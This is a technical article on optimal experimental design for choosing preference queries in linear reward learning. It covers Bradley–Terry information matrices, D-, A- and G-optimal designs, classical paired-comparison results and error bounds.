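# Optimal experimental design for choosing preference queries in linear reward learning

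## Choosing which response pairs to label

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing a limited number of measurements to estimate an unknown quantity as precisely as possible. In reward learning, the unknown quantity is a reward function, which scores a language model's responses by how much people would like them, and each measurement is an annotator's judgement about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these judgements and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs the same labels but trains the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model.

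Preference labels are expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on the method, puts the cost of good human data at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, note that in fields such as medical assistance each label may take an expert's careful attention. Generating another response from the language model costs very little by comparison. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, start from this difference in cost, which lets a developer generate many responses to each prompt, consider all the pairs they form, and pay for labels only on the most informative ones.

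The number of candidate pairs grows quickly with the number of responses per prompt. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) describes typical collections as having between 1,000 and 100,000 prompts, with one or a few dozen responses to each. Twelve responses to a prompt make 66 pairs, so 10,000 prompts make 660,000 pairs. A developer who can afford 20,000 labels must leave about 97% of them unlabelled.

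### The linear Bradley–Terry model

Most of the theory assumes that the reward is linear. A fixed feature map turns a prompt x and a response y into a list of d numbers, φ(x, y), usually the activations just before a language model's final layer. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, θᵀφ(x, y), and the weights θ are unknown. For two responses to the same prompt, the feature difference is

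z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂),

and the linear Bradley–Terry model gives the first response a probability σ(zᵀθ) of winning, where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) is the logistic function. Equal rewards make the comparison a coin toss. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. As Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, observe, this is ordinary logistic regression with z as the input, so a large body of older statistics applies to it directly.

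Assuming a linear reward limits which preferences the model can represent. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, fix the features for their analysis but note that the developers of InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, could also train them. If the features cannot represent what people prefer, the fitted reward will be biased, and more labels will not remove the bias.

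The model depends only on z, the difference between the two responses' features, so anything the responses share cancels. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) gives an example with three features, two that describe only the prompt and one that combines the prompt with the response. The first two entries of z are then always zero, so no number of comparisons can reveal the first two weights. Zhu and colleagues make the weights unique by requiring them to sum to zero, but one such equation cannot determine two free weights. The original Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a positive strength and uses no features, also lacks a unique solution, because multiplying every strength by the same positive constant changes no probability. As *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) explains,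 m items therefore have only m − 1 parameters.

Losing this information does not harm language model training. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change their ranking, and Han and colleagues show that the constant also cancels out of the policy that RLHF is meant to produce. However, a direction that no comparison can measure makes the matrices below impossible to invert. To fix this, one can drop the prompt-only features or add a small multiple of the identity matrix, and the formulas here assume one of these fixes.

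### How much a label reveals

Suppose annotators have labelled n pairs, and write yᵢ = 1 if the first response in pair i won and yᵢ = 0 if it lost. The log-likelihood of a candidate θ is

ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ [yᵢ log σ(zᵢᵀθ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(zᵢᵀθ))],

and the maximum likelihood fit θ̂ is the value that makes it largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition

Σᵢ (yᵢ − σ(zᵢᵀθ̂)) zᵢ = 0.

At θ̂, the gaps between actual and predicted outcomes sum to zero when weighted by any one feature. θ̂ has no closed-form expression, but the log-likelihood has a single peak, which standard software finds easily.

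How precisely the labels fix θ depends on how sharp the hump is, which is a matter of the second derivative. Differentiating once more, reversing the sign and dividing by n gives the Fisher information

H = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ,

where pᵢ = σ(zᵢᵀθ) is the win probability. With many labels, θ̂ is approximately normal around the true weights with covariance H⁻¹/n. The outcomes yᵢ have dropped out of the formula, and that is what makes planning possible: anyone with a guess at θ can work out how informative a pair will be before an annotator sees it.

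Each pair contributes the product of a matrix, zzᵀ, and a number, p(1 − p). The matrix measures how far apart the responses lie in feature space, and in which direction. Doubling the difference between the responses quadruples zzᵀ. If two responses differ only in length, a label on them carries information only about the weight on length. The number p(1 − p) is the variance of the label. It peaks at 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win, falls to 0.09 when one response wins 90% of the time, and is just under 0.01 at 99%. Shen and colleagues compare the lopsided case to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which gives little information about how good either player is.

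These two influences conflict, since a longer z tends to make the label more predictable. Take a single feature whose true weight is 1. At z = 0.5, the favoured response wins 62% of the time and the information is about 0.06. At z = 6, it almost always wins and the information is 0.09. The information is highest near z = 2.4, where it reaches 0.44 and the favoured response wins 92% of the time, so the most informative pair in this example is not a near-tie.

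The Stanford course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give the rule "Measure where uncertainty is highest." They first derive it for a test-taker with one unknown ability, where the information from a question is p(1 − p) and the best question is one the person has an even chance of answering correctly. For a response pair, the information also depends on z, the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. When the responses are nearly identical, p is close to 1/2 but z is close to zero, so a label provides almost no information.

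Some designs leave out p(1 − p) and use the design covariance V, the average of zzᵀ over the labelled pairs. V can be computed without knowing θ, and Shen and colleagues point out that it would be the exact Fisher information, up to a constant, if the responses followed a linear regression with Gaussian noise. Liu and colleagues correctly object that a design based on V is not guaranteed to be optimal for win-or-lose labels, though how much this matters depends on the pool. If κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) in the pool, then H lies between κV and V/4. With reward gaps of at most 1, κ is about 0.20, and H and V nearly agree up to scale. Once some gaps reach 5, κ drops to 0.007, and a design based on V may use much of the labelling budget on pairs whose outcome is nearly certain.

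### From chosen pairs to an error bound

The error that matters on a given pair is the difference between its estimated and true reward gaps, zᵀ(θ̂ − θ). For any invertible information matrix M, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits this error in two:

|zᵀ(θ̂ − θ)| ≤ √((θ̂ − θ)ᵀM(θ̂ − θ)) × √(zᵀM⁻¹z).

The right side is the product of the length of the parameter error measured in M and the length of z measured in M⁻¹. The inequality holds because the left side is the inner product of M^½(θ̂ − θ) and M^−½z, and an inner product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths.

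The split is useful because the parameter error, measured this way, has much the same bound for every choice of pairs. Taking M = V, Zhu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ it is at most

C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

where C is a constant and γ depends on how lopsided the win probabilities can get. The number of features and the number of labels appear in this expression, and the particular pairs do not. They come in through √(zᵀV⁻¹z), which is small when the labelled pairs cover the direction of z well and large when they cover it badly. Scheid and colleagues apply the same split to the pair formed by the truly best response and the one that the fitted reward ranks first, and so bound how much reward a wrong choice can lose.

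An experimenter can therefore shrink the bound by collecting more labels, which helps at the slow rate of 1/√n, or by choosing pairs that make zᵀV⁻¹z smaller. This quantity, or zᵀH⁻¹z in the version with label variances, is proportional to the pair's prediction variance. It controls only an upper bound on the error, which can be loose, so halving the bound need not halve the error.

### Designs and the confidence ellipsoid

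A design is a distribution over the pool that gives each pair its share of the labels. If a pair has a share of 2% and the budget is 1,000 labels, annotators judge that pair about 20 times, and each judgement is an independent draw under the model. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* does the same for longer lists of items, collecting answers in proportion to each list's probability. Theorists work with shares because finding the best exact (whole-number) allocation of n labels is a hard combinatorial problem, as *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes.

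Comparing designs requires a single number for how much information the labels provide, and the usual choices all describe the confidence ellipsoid, the region around θ̂ that contains the weights still compatible with the labels. With two weights, it is an ellipse centred on θ̂. The length of each axis is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the matching eigenvalue of H, so the ellipsoid is short in directions about which the labels provide a lot of information and long in the others.

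A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which minimises the volume of the ellipsoid. An A-optimal design minimises the trace of the inverse, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of the squared axis lengths, or the average variance of the weights. A G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction uncertainty among the pairs in the pool, where a pair's uncertainty is the width of the ellipsoid's projection onto the direction of z, multiplied by the length of z.

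Suppose 90% of the pairs in a pool differ only in a first feature, with z = (1, 0), and the other 10% differ only in a second, with z = (0, 1). Suppose also that every label is close to a coin toss, so that p(1 − p) is the same for all pairs and V is sufficient. Drawing pairs at random gives the first feature 90% of the labels and the second 10%, while the alternative in the table splits the labels evenly.

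| Quantity | Random draw (90:10) | Even split (50:50) |
|---|---|---|
| Determinant of V (D, larger is better) | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Trace of V⁻¹ (A, smaller is better) | 11.1 | 4 |
| Largest zᵀV⁻¹z in the pool (G, smaller is better) | 10 | 2 |
| Average zᵀV⁻¹z over the pool | 2 | 2 |

The random draw produces an ellipse three times as long as it is wide, and the even split turns it into a circle with 40% less area. The even split is better on all three criteria. But as the last row shows, its predictions averaged over the pool are no better than with the random draw, because the improvement on the rare pairs is offset by worse predictions on the common ones. A 75:25 split minimizes that average, bringing it down to 1.6.

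Liu and colleagues favor the D-criterion because a poorly measured direction anywhere in θ can lead to wrong rankings. Shen and colleagues favor it because it requires no matrix inversion and no list of cases to predict. The D- and G-criteria have the same optimal designs for V, by a 1960 theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, so the choice between them matters less than it seems. Zhao and Jun raise a more fundamental objection, which is that both criteria consider how wide the confidence intervals are but not where they lie. If the aim is to determine which response wins, a wide interval is good enough when it lies entirely above zero, whereas even a narrow one leaves the winner uncertain if it straddles zero.

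If we use H instead of V, the best design depends on the weights θ that we are collecting labels to estimate, because the win probabilities depend on θ. Statisticians call a design locally optimal if it is optimal for one assumed value of θ. The design may be poor if that value is far from the true one.

### Fixed, batched and sequential querying

One way to handle this is to choose every pair before collecting any labels, using V or a guess at θ. This fixed design suits how annotation works. Scheid and colleagues call it unrealistic to wait for feedback after every comparison, and Han and colleagues note that coordinating annotators is costly and is easier when the comparisons are ready in advance.

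At the other extreme, a fully sequential method picks a pair, waits for the label, refits θ̂ and picks again. Liu and colleagues compute p(1 − p) from the current estimate and query the pair that most increases the determinant of H, so the estimate of θ they use improves as labels come in. Zhu and colleagues describe a simpler rule that queries the pair past data cover worst, the one with the largest zᵀV⁻¹z. This rule also picks one pair at a time but doesn't use the labels, so with a fixed pool the whole sequence could be computed in advance.

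Batched querying lies between the sequential method and a fixed design. The experimenter sends out K pairs for labeling, refits the reward model when the labels return, and then chooses the next K. Setting K = 1 gives the sequential method, and setting K to the whole budget gives a fixed design. Liu and colleagues' batched version takes the K pairs with the highest scores. Near-duplicate pairs have nearly equal scores, so a batch can contain much the same comparison several times.

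Choosing pairs based on earlier labels also weakens the theoretical guarantees. In *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove that for a fixed design with enough data, the error on any one pair is at most a constant times √(zᵀH⁻¹z / n), times the square root of a logarithm, with no separate factor for the number of features, d. Their proof requires each label to depend only on its own pair. A sequential method breaks this condition because early labels help decide which pairs come later. They compare their bound with one that allows adaptive choice, which is wider by a factor of about √d.

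### The baseline and the two questions

Uniform sampling, which many papers call random sampling, draws pairs from the pool with equal probability. This is close to the usual practice, which Scheid and colleagues describe as generating several responses to a prompt and picking two at random for the annotators. Uniform sampling needs no features, no estimate of θ and no optimisation, so a more complex design is worth using only if it performs better. It also allocates labels in proportion to how common each kind of pair is, which is sensible if the reward model will later be used on the same mix.

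According to the Stanford slides, well-chosen comparisons can save 80% of the annotation cost. In the toy pool, an optimal design achieves exactly this saving for the rare pairs. It reduces their prediction variance from 10 to 2, so a fifth of the labels gives the same precision. The same design saves nothing when the error is averaged over the pool. Any claimed saving therefore needs to specify which error it refers to and how uneven the pool was to begin with.

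A better estimate of θ does not guarantee that the trained model will behave better. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which a policy that always picks the response with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for every sample size above one, even though their bound on the parameter error keeps shrinking. The policy fails because of poor coverage, since a response that rarely appears in the data can get the highest fitted reward by chance. Active selection may also add little if the responses come from the model in training and already form a rich and relevant pool. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) raises this question and compares an active selection rule with random choice at equal label budgets.

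## Classical results on paired comparison designs

Statisticians had studied how to choose pairs for decades before anyone trained a language model on preferences. In 1929, Ernst Zermelo rated chess players using what is now called the Bradley–Terry model. Bradley's review *Paired Comparisons* lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the field's main applications. In this literature, an option's reward is called its utility.

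The experiments are either tournaments or marketing studies. In a tournament, each player has their own free parameter. In a marketing study, the researcher describes each product by a few attributes, such as size and price, and assumes that each attribute adds a fixed amount to the product's reward. Both are cases of the linear Bradley–Terry model. In a marketing study, the attributes are the features. A tournament has one feature per player, so z has one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere.

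In both kinds of experiment, as in reward learning, the best design depends on the unknown θ. *Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model* (Graßhoff and Schwabe, 2008) shows that the structure of the locally optimal design changes substantially with θ, even in simple examples. Statisticians have dealt with this by assuming that all rewards are equal, averaging over a prior for θ, or revising the design as answers arrive.

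### Assuming equal rewards

If all rewards are equal, each option in a pair is chosen with probability 1/2, and H is V/4. Großmann, Holling and colleagues point out in *A Comparison of Efficient Designs for Choices Between Two Options* that, in this case, a design that is optimal for linear regression on paired differences is also optimal for choices. The regression designs often need far fewer distinct pairs for estimating main effects, the separate effects of each attribute.

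In 1978, El-Helbawy and Bradley studied the factorial case, in which products combine several attributes. They worked with contrasts, which are weighted sums of the products' parameters with weights that add up to zero. One example is the average parameter for sweetened drinks minus the average for unsweetened ones. Setting some contrasts to zero, such as those for interactions between attributes, leaves fewer parameters to estimate.

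To see the gain from such a design, suppose products have ten two-level attributes, coded −1 and +1, and only main effects matter. Each entry of z is then 0 if the two products share a level and ±2 if they differ. Spreading the labels evenly over all pairs of exact opposites makes V equal to 4 times the identity matrix, the largest value possible. Under uniform sampling, two products differ on only about half their attributes, so V is about 2 times the identity.

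The usual way to compare such designs is D-efficiency. With d free parameters, it is

(det H of the design / det H of the D-optimal design)^(1/d),

and its inverse is the factor by which the number of labels must grow to match the optimal design. Uniform sampling has a D-efficiency of about one half here, so it needs twice the labels. The saving requires no knowledge of θ beyond the assumption of equal rewards, because it comes entirely from longer feature differences.

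It also depends on having the right features. The interaction between two attributes is the product of their codes, and flipping both codes leaves that product unchanged. Pairs of exact opposites therefore give no information about two-way interactions. *Optimal Paired Comparison Designs for First Order Interactions* (Grasshoff, Grossmann and colleagues) derives optimal designs for models with these interactions. With two levels per attribute, the alternatives in a pair should differ on roughly half the attributes. *Optimal Designs for Second-Order Interactions in Paired Comparison Experiments with Binary Attributes* (2018) extends the theory to interactions among three attributes.

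### Three responses, worked in full

What goes wrong when rewards are not equal is easiest to see with three responses to one prompt. Let their rewards be 0, t and 2t, with a free parameter for each. Write w₁₂, w₁₃ and w₂₃ for the shares of the labels, λ for p(1 − p), and q = λw for the information that a pair contributes. Fixing the first reward at zero leaves two unknowns, and the information matrix has rows

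(q₁₂ + q₂₃, −q₂₃) and (−q₂₃, q₁₃ + q₂₃).

Multiplying out gives

det H = q₁₂q₁₃ + q₁₂q₂₃ + q₁₃q₂₃.

Each term corresponds to a spanning tree, a set of pairs that links all the responses without forming a loop. Three responses have three such trees. *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians* (Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe, 2022) uses Kirchhoff's theorem to write the determinant this way for any number of responses.

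At t = 0 the three pairs are equally informative and each gets a third of the labels. As t grows, the outcome of the outer pair becomes predictable faster than the other two. To find out when it stops being worth labelling, start from a design that ignores it. The determinant is then λ₁₂λ₂₃w₁₂w₂₃, and the best choice is to give each neighbouring pair half the labels. Now move a small share ε to the outer pair, half of it from each neighbour. Since λ₁₂ = λ₂₃, the determinant becomes

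λ₁₂²(1 − ε)²/4 + λ₁₂λ₁₃ε(1 − ε),

whose slope at ε = 0 is λ₁₂(λ₁₃ − λ₁₂/2). The move helps only if λ₁₃ is more than half of λ₁₂. Röttger and colleagues' general solution for three alternatives gives the matching condition for unequal spacing: the outer pair gets no labels once

1/λ₁₃ ≥ 1/λ₁₂ + 1/λ₂₃.

Here 1/λ is the variance of a pair's reward gap when estimated from a single label on that pair. At the threshold, one label on the outer pair estimates its gap no more precisely than the sum of the estimates from one label on each neighbouring pair, and those two labels also estimate the two smaller gaps.

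For a reward gap u, 1/λ equals 2 + 2cosh(u). Substituting this into the condition gives cosh²(t) − cosh(t) − 1 ≥ 0. The threshold is therefore t ≈ 1.06, where cosh(t) equals the golden ratio, about 1.618. At this threshold, the better response wins 74% of the time in a neighbouring pair and 89% of the time in the outer pair.

| t | Better response wins: neighbours | Better response wins: outer pair | Optimal share for the outer pair | D-efficiency of equal allocation |
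|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 29% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 6% | 0.96 |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 0% | 0.77 |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% | 0% | 0.70 |

At t = 2, λ₁₂ is 0.105 and λ₁₃ is 0.018. The determinant is 0.00164 under equal allocation and 0.00276 under the optimal design. The square root of their ratio is 0.77, so equal allocation needs about 30% more labels. Predictable outcomes increase the number of labels needed, and most of that increase remains under any design. Even the optimal design at t = 2 needs 2.7 times as many labels as the optimal design at t = 0 to produce a confidence region of the same size.

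Equal allocation cannot do much worse than this with three responses. As t grows, its efficiency falls towards two thirds, because at worst it wastes the third of the labels that go to the outer pair. With four well-separated responses, three of the six pairs are useless, and equal allocation needs twice as many labels as the optimal design. The other three pairs form a chain, with each response compared only to the next one up. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* proves that whenever a D-optimal design uses the fewest pairs that can identify the rewards, those pairs form such a chain.

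The gain from a locally optimal design therefore depends on how far apart the rewards are. Röttger and colleagues simulated experiments in which each question asks people to pick the best of three options drawn from a set of six, with rewards drawn from a normal distribution. When the standard deviation was 0.5, a design that spread the questions evenly over all twenty possible sets of three had an average D-efficiency of 0.99. This fell to 0.89 at a standard deviation of 1 and 0.54 at 2, where the optimal design used only about six of the twenty sets.

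They also looked at real comparisons, including 633 matches among 13 Indian Premier League cricket teams. An even schedule would have had an efficiency of 0.99, while the actual schedule had 0.78. In a survey of 124 people about images of climate change, the even design reached 0.97. The teams and the images were too closely matched for a locally optimal design to add much. All these efficiencies compare a simple design with one computed from the true or fitted rewards, so they give the most a designer could gain by knowing θ in advance.

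### Utility balance

Marketing researchers drew a practical rule from the same formula. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, observed that designers had traditionally assumed all coefficients to be zero, although they usually had some idea of what people liked. They recommended using reasonable guesses of the coefficients to build questions whose options are close in reward, a property they called utility balance.

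The advantage can be large even when the feature differences stay the same length. In an example with four attributes coded −1 and +1, each with a weight of 0.5, a product with the better level of every attribute is chosen over its exact opposite 98% of the time. If each product instead has the better level of two attributes, each is chosen half the time. Both pairs differ on all four attributes, so their feature differences are equally long, but a label on the second pair carries 14 times as much information.

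Huber and Zwerina traded off utility balance (options in a question have similar estimated utilities) against orthogonality (attributes vary independently of one another), level balance (each level appears equally often) and minimal overlap (options in a question share few levels). One of their methods swaps levels between the options in a question, and the other relabels the levels of an attribute throughout the design. Their procedure cut the number of respondents needed for a given error by 10–50% across five designs. The gains were smaller but still substantial when the prior guesses about the utility weights were badly wrong.

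An optimal design must include some unbalanced pairs. If zᵀθ = 0 for every pair, then Hθ = 0, and no number of labels can determine the overall scale of θ. The scale does not affect which response ranks higher, but it affects how strongly a trained model should favour the better one. In *Utility Balance and Design Optimality in Logistic Models*, Schwabe, Graßhoff and colleagues obtain optimal designs that come close to utility balance for problems in which one quantitative attribute can take any value.

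The calculation also assumes that people answer hard questions as carefully as easy ones. Closely matched options might tire or confuse them. If respondents guess on 30% of the balanced pairs, a label on such a pair carries about half the information the formula predicts, which would cancel much of the saving Huber and Zwerina found. Machine learning researchers have since tested how reliable labels on near-ties are.

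### Priors and worst cases

A locally optimal design can lose much of its efficiency if the guess at θ is wrong. In the earlier example of three responses at t = 2, a designer who expects the second response to rank in the middle labels only the two pairs that contain it. If another response is actually in the middle, one of those pairs has a gap of 4 and the design's efficiency drops to 0.41, compared with 0.77 for equal allocation.

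Bayesian designs for choice experiments deal with this by putting a prior distribution on θ and maximising the average of log det H over it. In practice, a computer draws many values of θ from the prior, computes log det H for each, and adjusts the shares to raise the average. If the designer is 80% sure that the second response is in the middle and splits the remaining probability evenly between the other two, the Bayesian design gives the outer pair about 7% of the labels.

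| Design at t = 2 | D-efficiency if the guess is right | D-efficiency if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Locally optimal, 0% to the outer pair | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Bayesian, 7% to the outer pair | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Equal allocation | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Giving the outer pair a small share of the comparisons does little harm if the guess is right and helps noticeably if it is wrong. However, this benefit comes from the information in the prior. If the designer considers every order equally likely, the three pairs look alike and the Bayesian design divides the comparisons equally among them.

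Graßhoff and Schwabe instead propose maximin efficient designs, which have the highest guaranteed efficiency over all values of θ. For three responses with free parameters, the maximin efficient design is again equal allocation, and its efficiency is always at least two thirds. Any other design gives some pair less than a third of the labels, so its efficiency falls below two thirds if the responses in that pair are neighbours in a widely spaced ranking.

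Huber and Zwerina found that gains remained even when the guesses were bad, which is more encouraging than the 0.41 above. Their products shared a few attributes, whereas in the three-response example, guessing the wrong order moves half the labels onto a nearly useless pair. Neither result shows how much worse a bad guess would make the design for a large pool of language model responses.

### Adapting the pairs to earlier answers

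The remaining option is to learn θ during the experiment. Tournament organisers have long done this informally. The Swiss system, common in chess, pairs players with similar scores in each round, so the pairings become more balanced as results come in. In *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, Glickman and Jensen argue that standard designs make it hard to use prior information and that pairing methods that do use it are often ad hoc. They treat pairing as a Bayesian optimal design problem, using what is known about the players to help decide who should meet.

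Adaptive questions can also distort the estimates. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* analyses a product with two binary attributes, where each new question pairs options with nearly equal estimated value. The estimates of both attributes' values are biased upward, proportionally more for the smaller value. The bias arises because random error in early answers affects which questions are asked later. The same dependence weakens the guarantees for sequential reward learning. The proof covers questions that ask how much better one product is than another, so the size of the bias may differ for labels that record only the winner.

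### The comparison graph

A comparison graph has a point for each item and a line for each compared pair. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, asked which graphs give the smallest worst-case error when the pairs are fixed in advance and the rewards lie within a known range. Their bounds depend on the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, which in this setting is the design covariance V.

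For m items and n labels, the best possible squared error in the rewards grows as m²/n. Comparing all pairs equally often (a complete graph) achieves this rate. A star, which compares every other item with one central item, also achieves it, as does an expander, a sparse graph with a fixed number of comparisons per item but short routes between any two items. A chain's error grows at least as fast as m³/n. In simulations with Gaussian instead of logistic noise, chains also had some of the largest errors, and complete graphs and stars the smallest.

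The chain fails because estimating the gap between its two ends requires adding up all the gaps in between, so errors accumulate. In a star, any two items are at most two steps apart. When all rewards are nearly equal, the total squared error with a chain is 4.3 times that with a complete graph for 12 items and 34 times for 100 items. With a star, it is about twice that of the complete graph in both cases. The D-criterion does not distinguish the chain from the star when rewards are equal, because both are spanning trees with comparisons split equally among their edges and therefore have the same determinant.

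A chain was nevertheless the best design for widely spaced rewards. The results are compatible because Shah and colleagues keep the range of rewards fixed as the number of items grows. For a chain to be D-optimal with 12 responses whose rewards are evenly spaced, adjacent rewards must differ by at least 1.06, and the worst response would then beat the best about once in 100,000 comparisons. Few sets of responses to a single prompt are likely to be so spread out. If the rewards are closer and the budget is small, Shah and colleagues' results favour an expander over a complete graph, which needs at least m(m − 1)/2 labels for m items, one for each pair.

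### From small experiments to large pools

The information formula applies unchanged to language models, and the best design still depends on θ, but the tournament model does not scale. Han and colleagues call it the tabular case, in which every response to every prompt has its own parameter. With 10,000 prompts and 12 responses to each, there are 110,000 free rewards after one is fixed per prompt. Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the comparison graph has 10,000 separate pieces. Connecting each piece takes at least 11 labels, or 110,000 in total, so a budget of 20,000 labels is far too small. Shared features solve this problem because a label on one prompt then also gives information about the rewards of responses to other prompts.

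Shared features also remove most of the symmetry that made the classical problems solvable. Even with free parameters, explicit formulas for designs that use every pair did not cover five alternatives until Röttger and colleagues' work in 2022. In a factorial experiment, the researcher chooses the products' attributes and can make two products differ on every attribute while keeping their rewards equal. With a pool of generated responses, the designer is limited to the feature differences the language model happened to produce. Two responses may have similar rewards because their strengths offset each other or because they say nearly the same thing, and in the second case the label provides almost no information. Utility balance alone does not distinguish these cases, so the designer has to compute p(1 − p)zzᵀ for the actual pairs.

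Designs based on V still assume equal rewards, but the assumption is more useful with arbitrary features. In the three-response example, it led back to equal allocation. In a pool where some feature directions are rare, as in the earlier 90:10 example, a V-optimal design can differ greatly from uniform sampling without any guess at θ.

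## Error guarantees for designs fixed in advance

For a design based on V, the 1960 theorem of Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz and a bound on the error in θ together limit the fitted reward's error on every pair in the pool.

### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

Take a finite pool whose feature differences span all d dimensions. If a design gives the pair with feature difference z a share w(z) of the labels, its design covariance is V = Σ w(z) zzᵀ. The theorem states that three conditions on a design are equivalent:

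- It maximises the determinant of V (D-optimality).
- It minimises the largest prediction variance zᵀV⁻¹z in the pool (G-optimality).
- Its largest prediction variance in the pool is exactly d.

The theorem adds that at least one such design labels no more than d(d + 1)/2 different pairs.

The value d does not depend on how many pairs the pool contains, how common each kind is, or how long the feature differences are. For example, doubling every z quadruples V and leaves zᵀV⁻¹z unchanged.

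The proof is short. Averaging the prediction variance over a design's own labels gives

Σ w(z) zᵀV⁻¹z = tr(V⁻¹ Σ w(z) zzᵀ) = tr(V⁻¹V) = d.

The average is d for every design, good or bad, so the largest prediction variance can never be below d. It remains to show that a D-optimal design reaches this floor. Move a small share ε of the labels to some pair z, taking it from all the others in proportion. The design covariance becomes (1 − ε)V + εzzᵀ, and the slope of its log-determinant at ε = 0 is

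tr(V⁻¹(zzᵀ − V)) = zᵀV⁻¹z − d.

If the determinant is as large as possible, this slope cannot be positive for any pair, so no prediction variance exceeds d. Conversely, if no prediction variance exceeds d, no small move raises the determinant. Because the log-determinant is concave in the shares, the design then has the largest determinant of any design.

The prediction variances of the labelled pairs average d and none exceeds d, so every labelled pair has a variance of exactly d. A pair with a smaller variance gets no labels.

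The limit on the number of pairs follows from Carathéodory's theorem. V is a weighted average of the matrices zzᵀ, and a symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries. Any weighted average in a space of that dimension can be written using at most d(d + 1)/2 + 1 points. The optimal V needs at most d(d + 1)/2 because it lies on the boundary of the set of achievable averages. If it lay inside, another design would achieve a slightly scaled-up V, which has a larger determinant.

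A pool of three pairs with feature differences (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) reaches this limit. With a third of the labels on each pair, all three prediction variances are 2, so the design is optimal and uses all 2 × 3/2 = 3 pairs. If the third difference is shortened to (0.6, 0.6), splitting the labels evenly between the first two pairs gives prediction variances of 2, 2 and 1.44. No variance exceeds 2, so the theorem shows that this split is optimal without a search over other designs.

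With 100 features, the limit is 5,050 pairs, a small fraction of a pool of 660,000. The last layer of many mid-sized language models has 4,096 features. With that many, the limit is 8.4 million pairs, which is larger than the pool, so it has no effect unless the developer first reduces the number of features.

A designer with a guess at θ can apply the theorem to H by replacing each z with √(p(1 − p)) z. Under the D-optimal design, the maximum of p(1 − p)zᵀH⁻¹z is then d, but the plain variance zᵀH⁻¹z can be much larger. The guarantee on the reward gap is loosest for the pairs whose winner is easiest to predict. In the earlier example with rewards 0, 2 and 4, the D-optimal design gives each neighbouring pair a plain variance of 19 and the outer pair 38.

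### A bound for every pair at once

The earlier split bounds the error on a pair by the length of the parameter error, measured in V, times √(zᵀV⁻¹z). Zhu and colleagues' theorem limits the first factor with probability at least 1 − δ, and for a D-optimal design the second is at most √d. Multiplying the two limits, with C and γ as in their theorem, gives

|zᵀ(θ̂ − θ)| ≤ (C/γ) √(d(d + log(1/δ))/n).

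This guarantee holds for all pairs in the pool simultaneously. The argument uses probability only to show that θ̂ is close to θ in the metric of V. The rest is algebra that works for any z, so the bound does not depend on the size of the pool. For a fixed confidence level, the error scales as d/√n, so doubling the number of features requires about four times as many labels to keep the same error.

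The calculation treats the shares as exact, but the budget times a share is rarely a whole number. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* rounds every non-zero count up, which adds at most d(d + 1)/2 labels for d features. With 100 features and a budget of 20,000 labels, this could require about 25% more labels than planned.

A finite pool of pairs allows a tighter bound. Jun and colleagues' bound for fixed designs covers one pair at a time and has no separate factor for the number of features. Allowing each of L pairs a failure probability of δ/L extends the bound to all of them, with a total failure probability of at most δ. With a D-optimal design, the error is then of order √(d log(L/δ)/n), with a constant that depends on how predictable the labels are. For 660,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 16. It replaces a factor of d, so with 100 features the bound is about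 2.5 times smaller, ignoring constants. This saving requires choosing the pairs without looking at earlier labels.

### Regret with explicit constants

Scheid and colleagues extend the argument to choosing the best response to each prompt. They measure the largest regret over all prompts, where regret is the true reward of the best response minus that of the response the fitted reward ranks first. Because the fitted reward scores its choice at least as high as the truly best response, the regret is at most the fitted reward's error in the reward difference between the two, which the bound for all pairs already covers.

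They assume that the feature vectors and θ each have length at most 1 and that n is at least d². The design need not be exactly optimal, as long as its largest prediction variance is within 50% of the minimum. The expected regret is then at most

30 (d + 2)/√n × √log((4n + 1)/d^(1−1/d)) + 31/√n.

Most of the factor of 30 comes from the logistic model. The length limits keep every reward gap within 2, so the better response wins at most 88% of the time and p(1 − p) is at least 0.1. Dividing by 0.1 gives a factor of 10. Moving θ̂ back into the unit ball when it falls outside multiplies the bound by 2, and using an approximate design multiplies it by 1.5. If reward gaps could reach 5, the factor of 10 would become 150 under the same proof.

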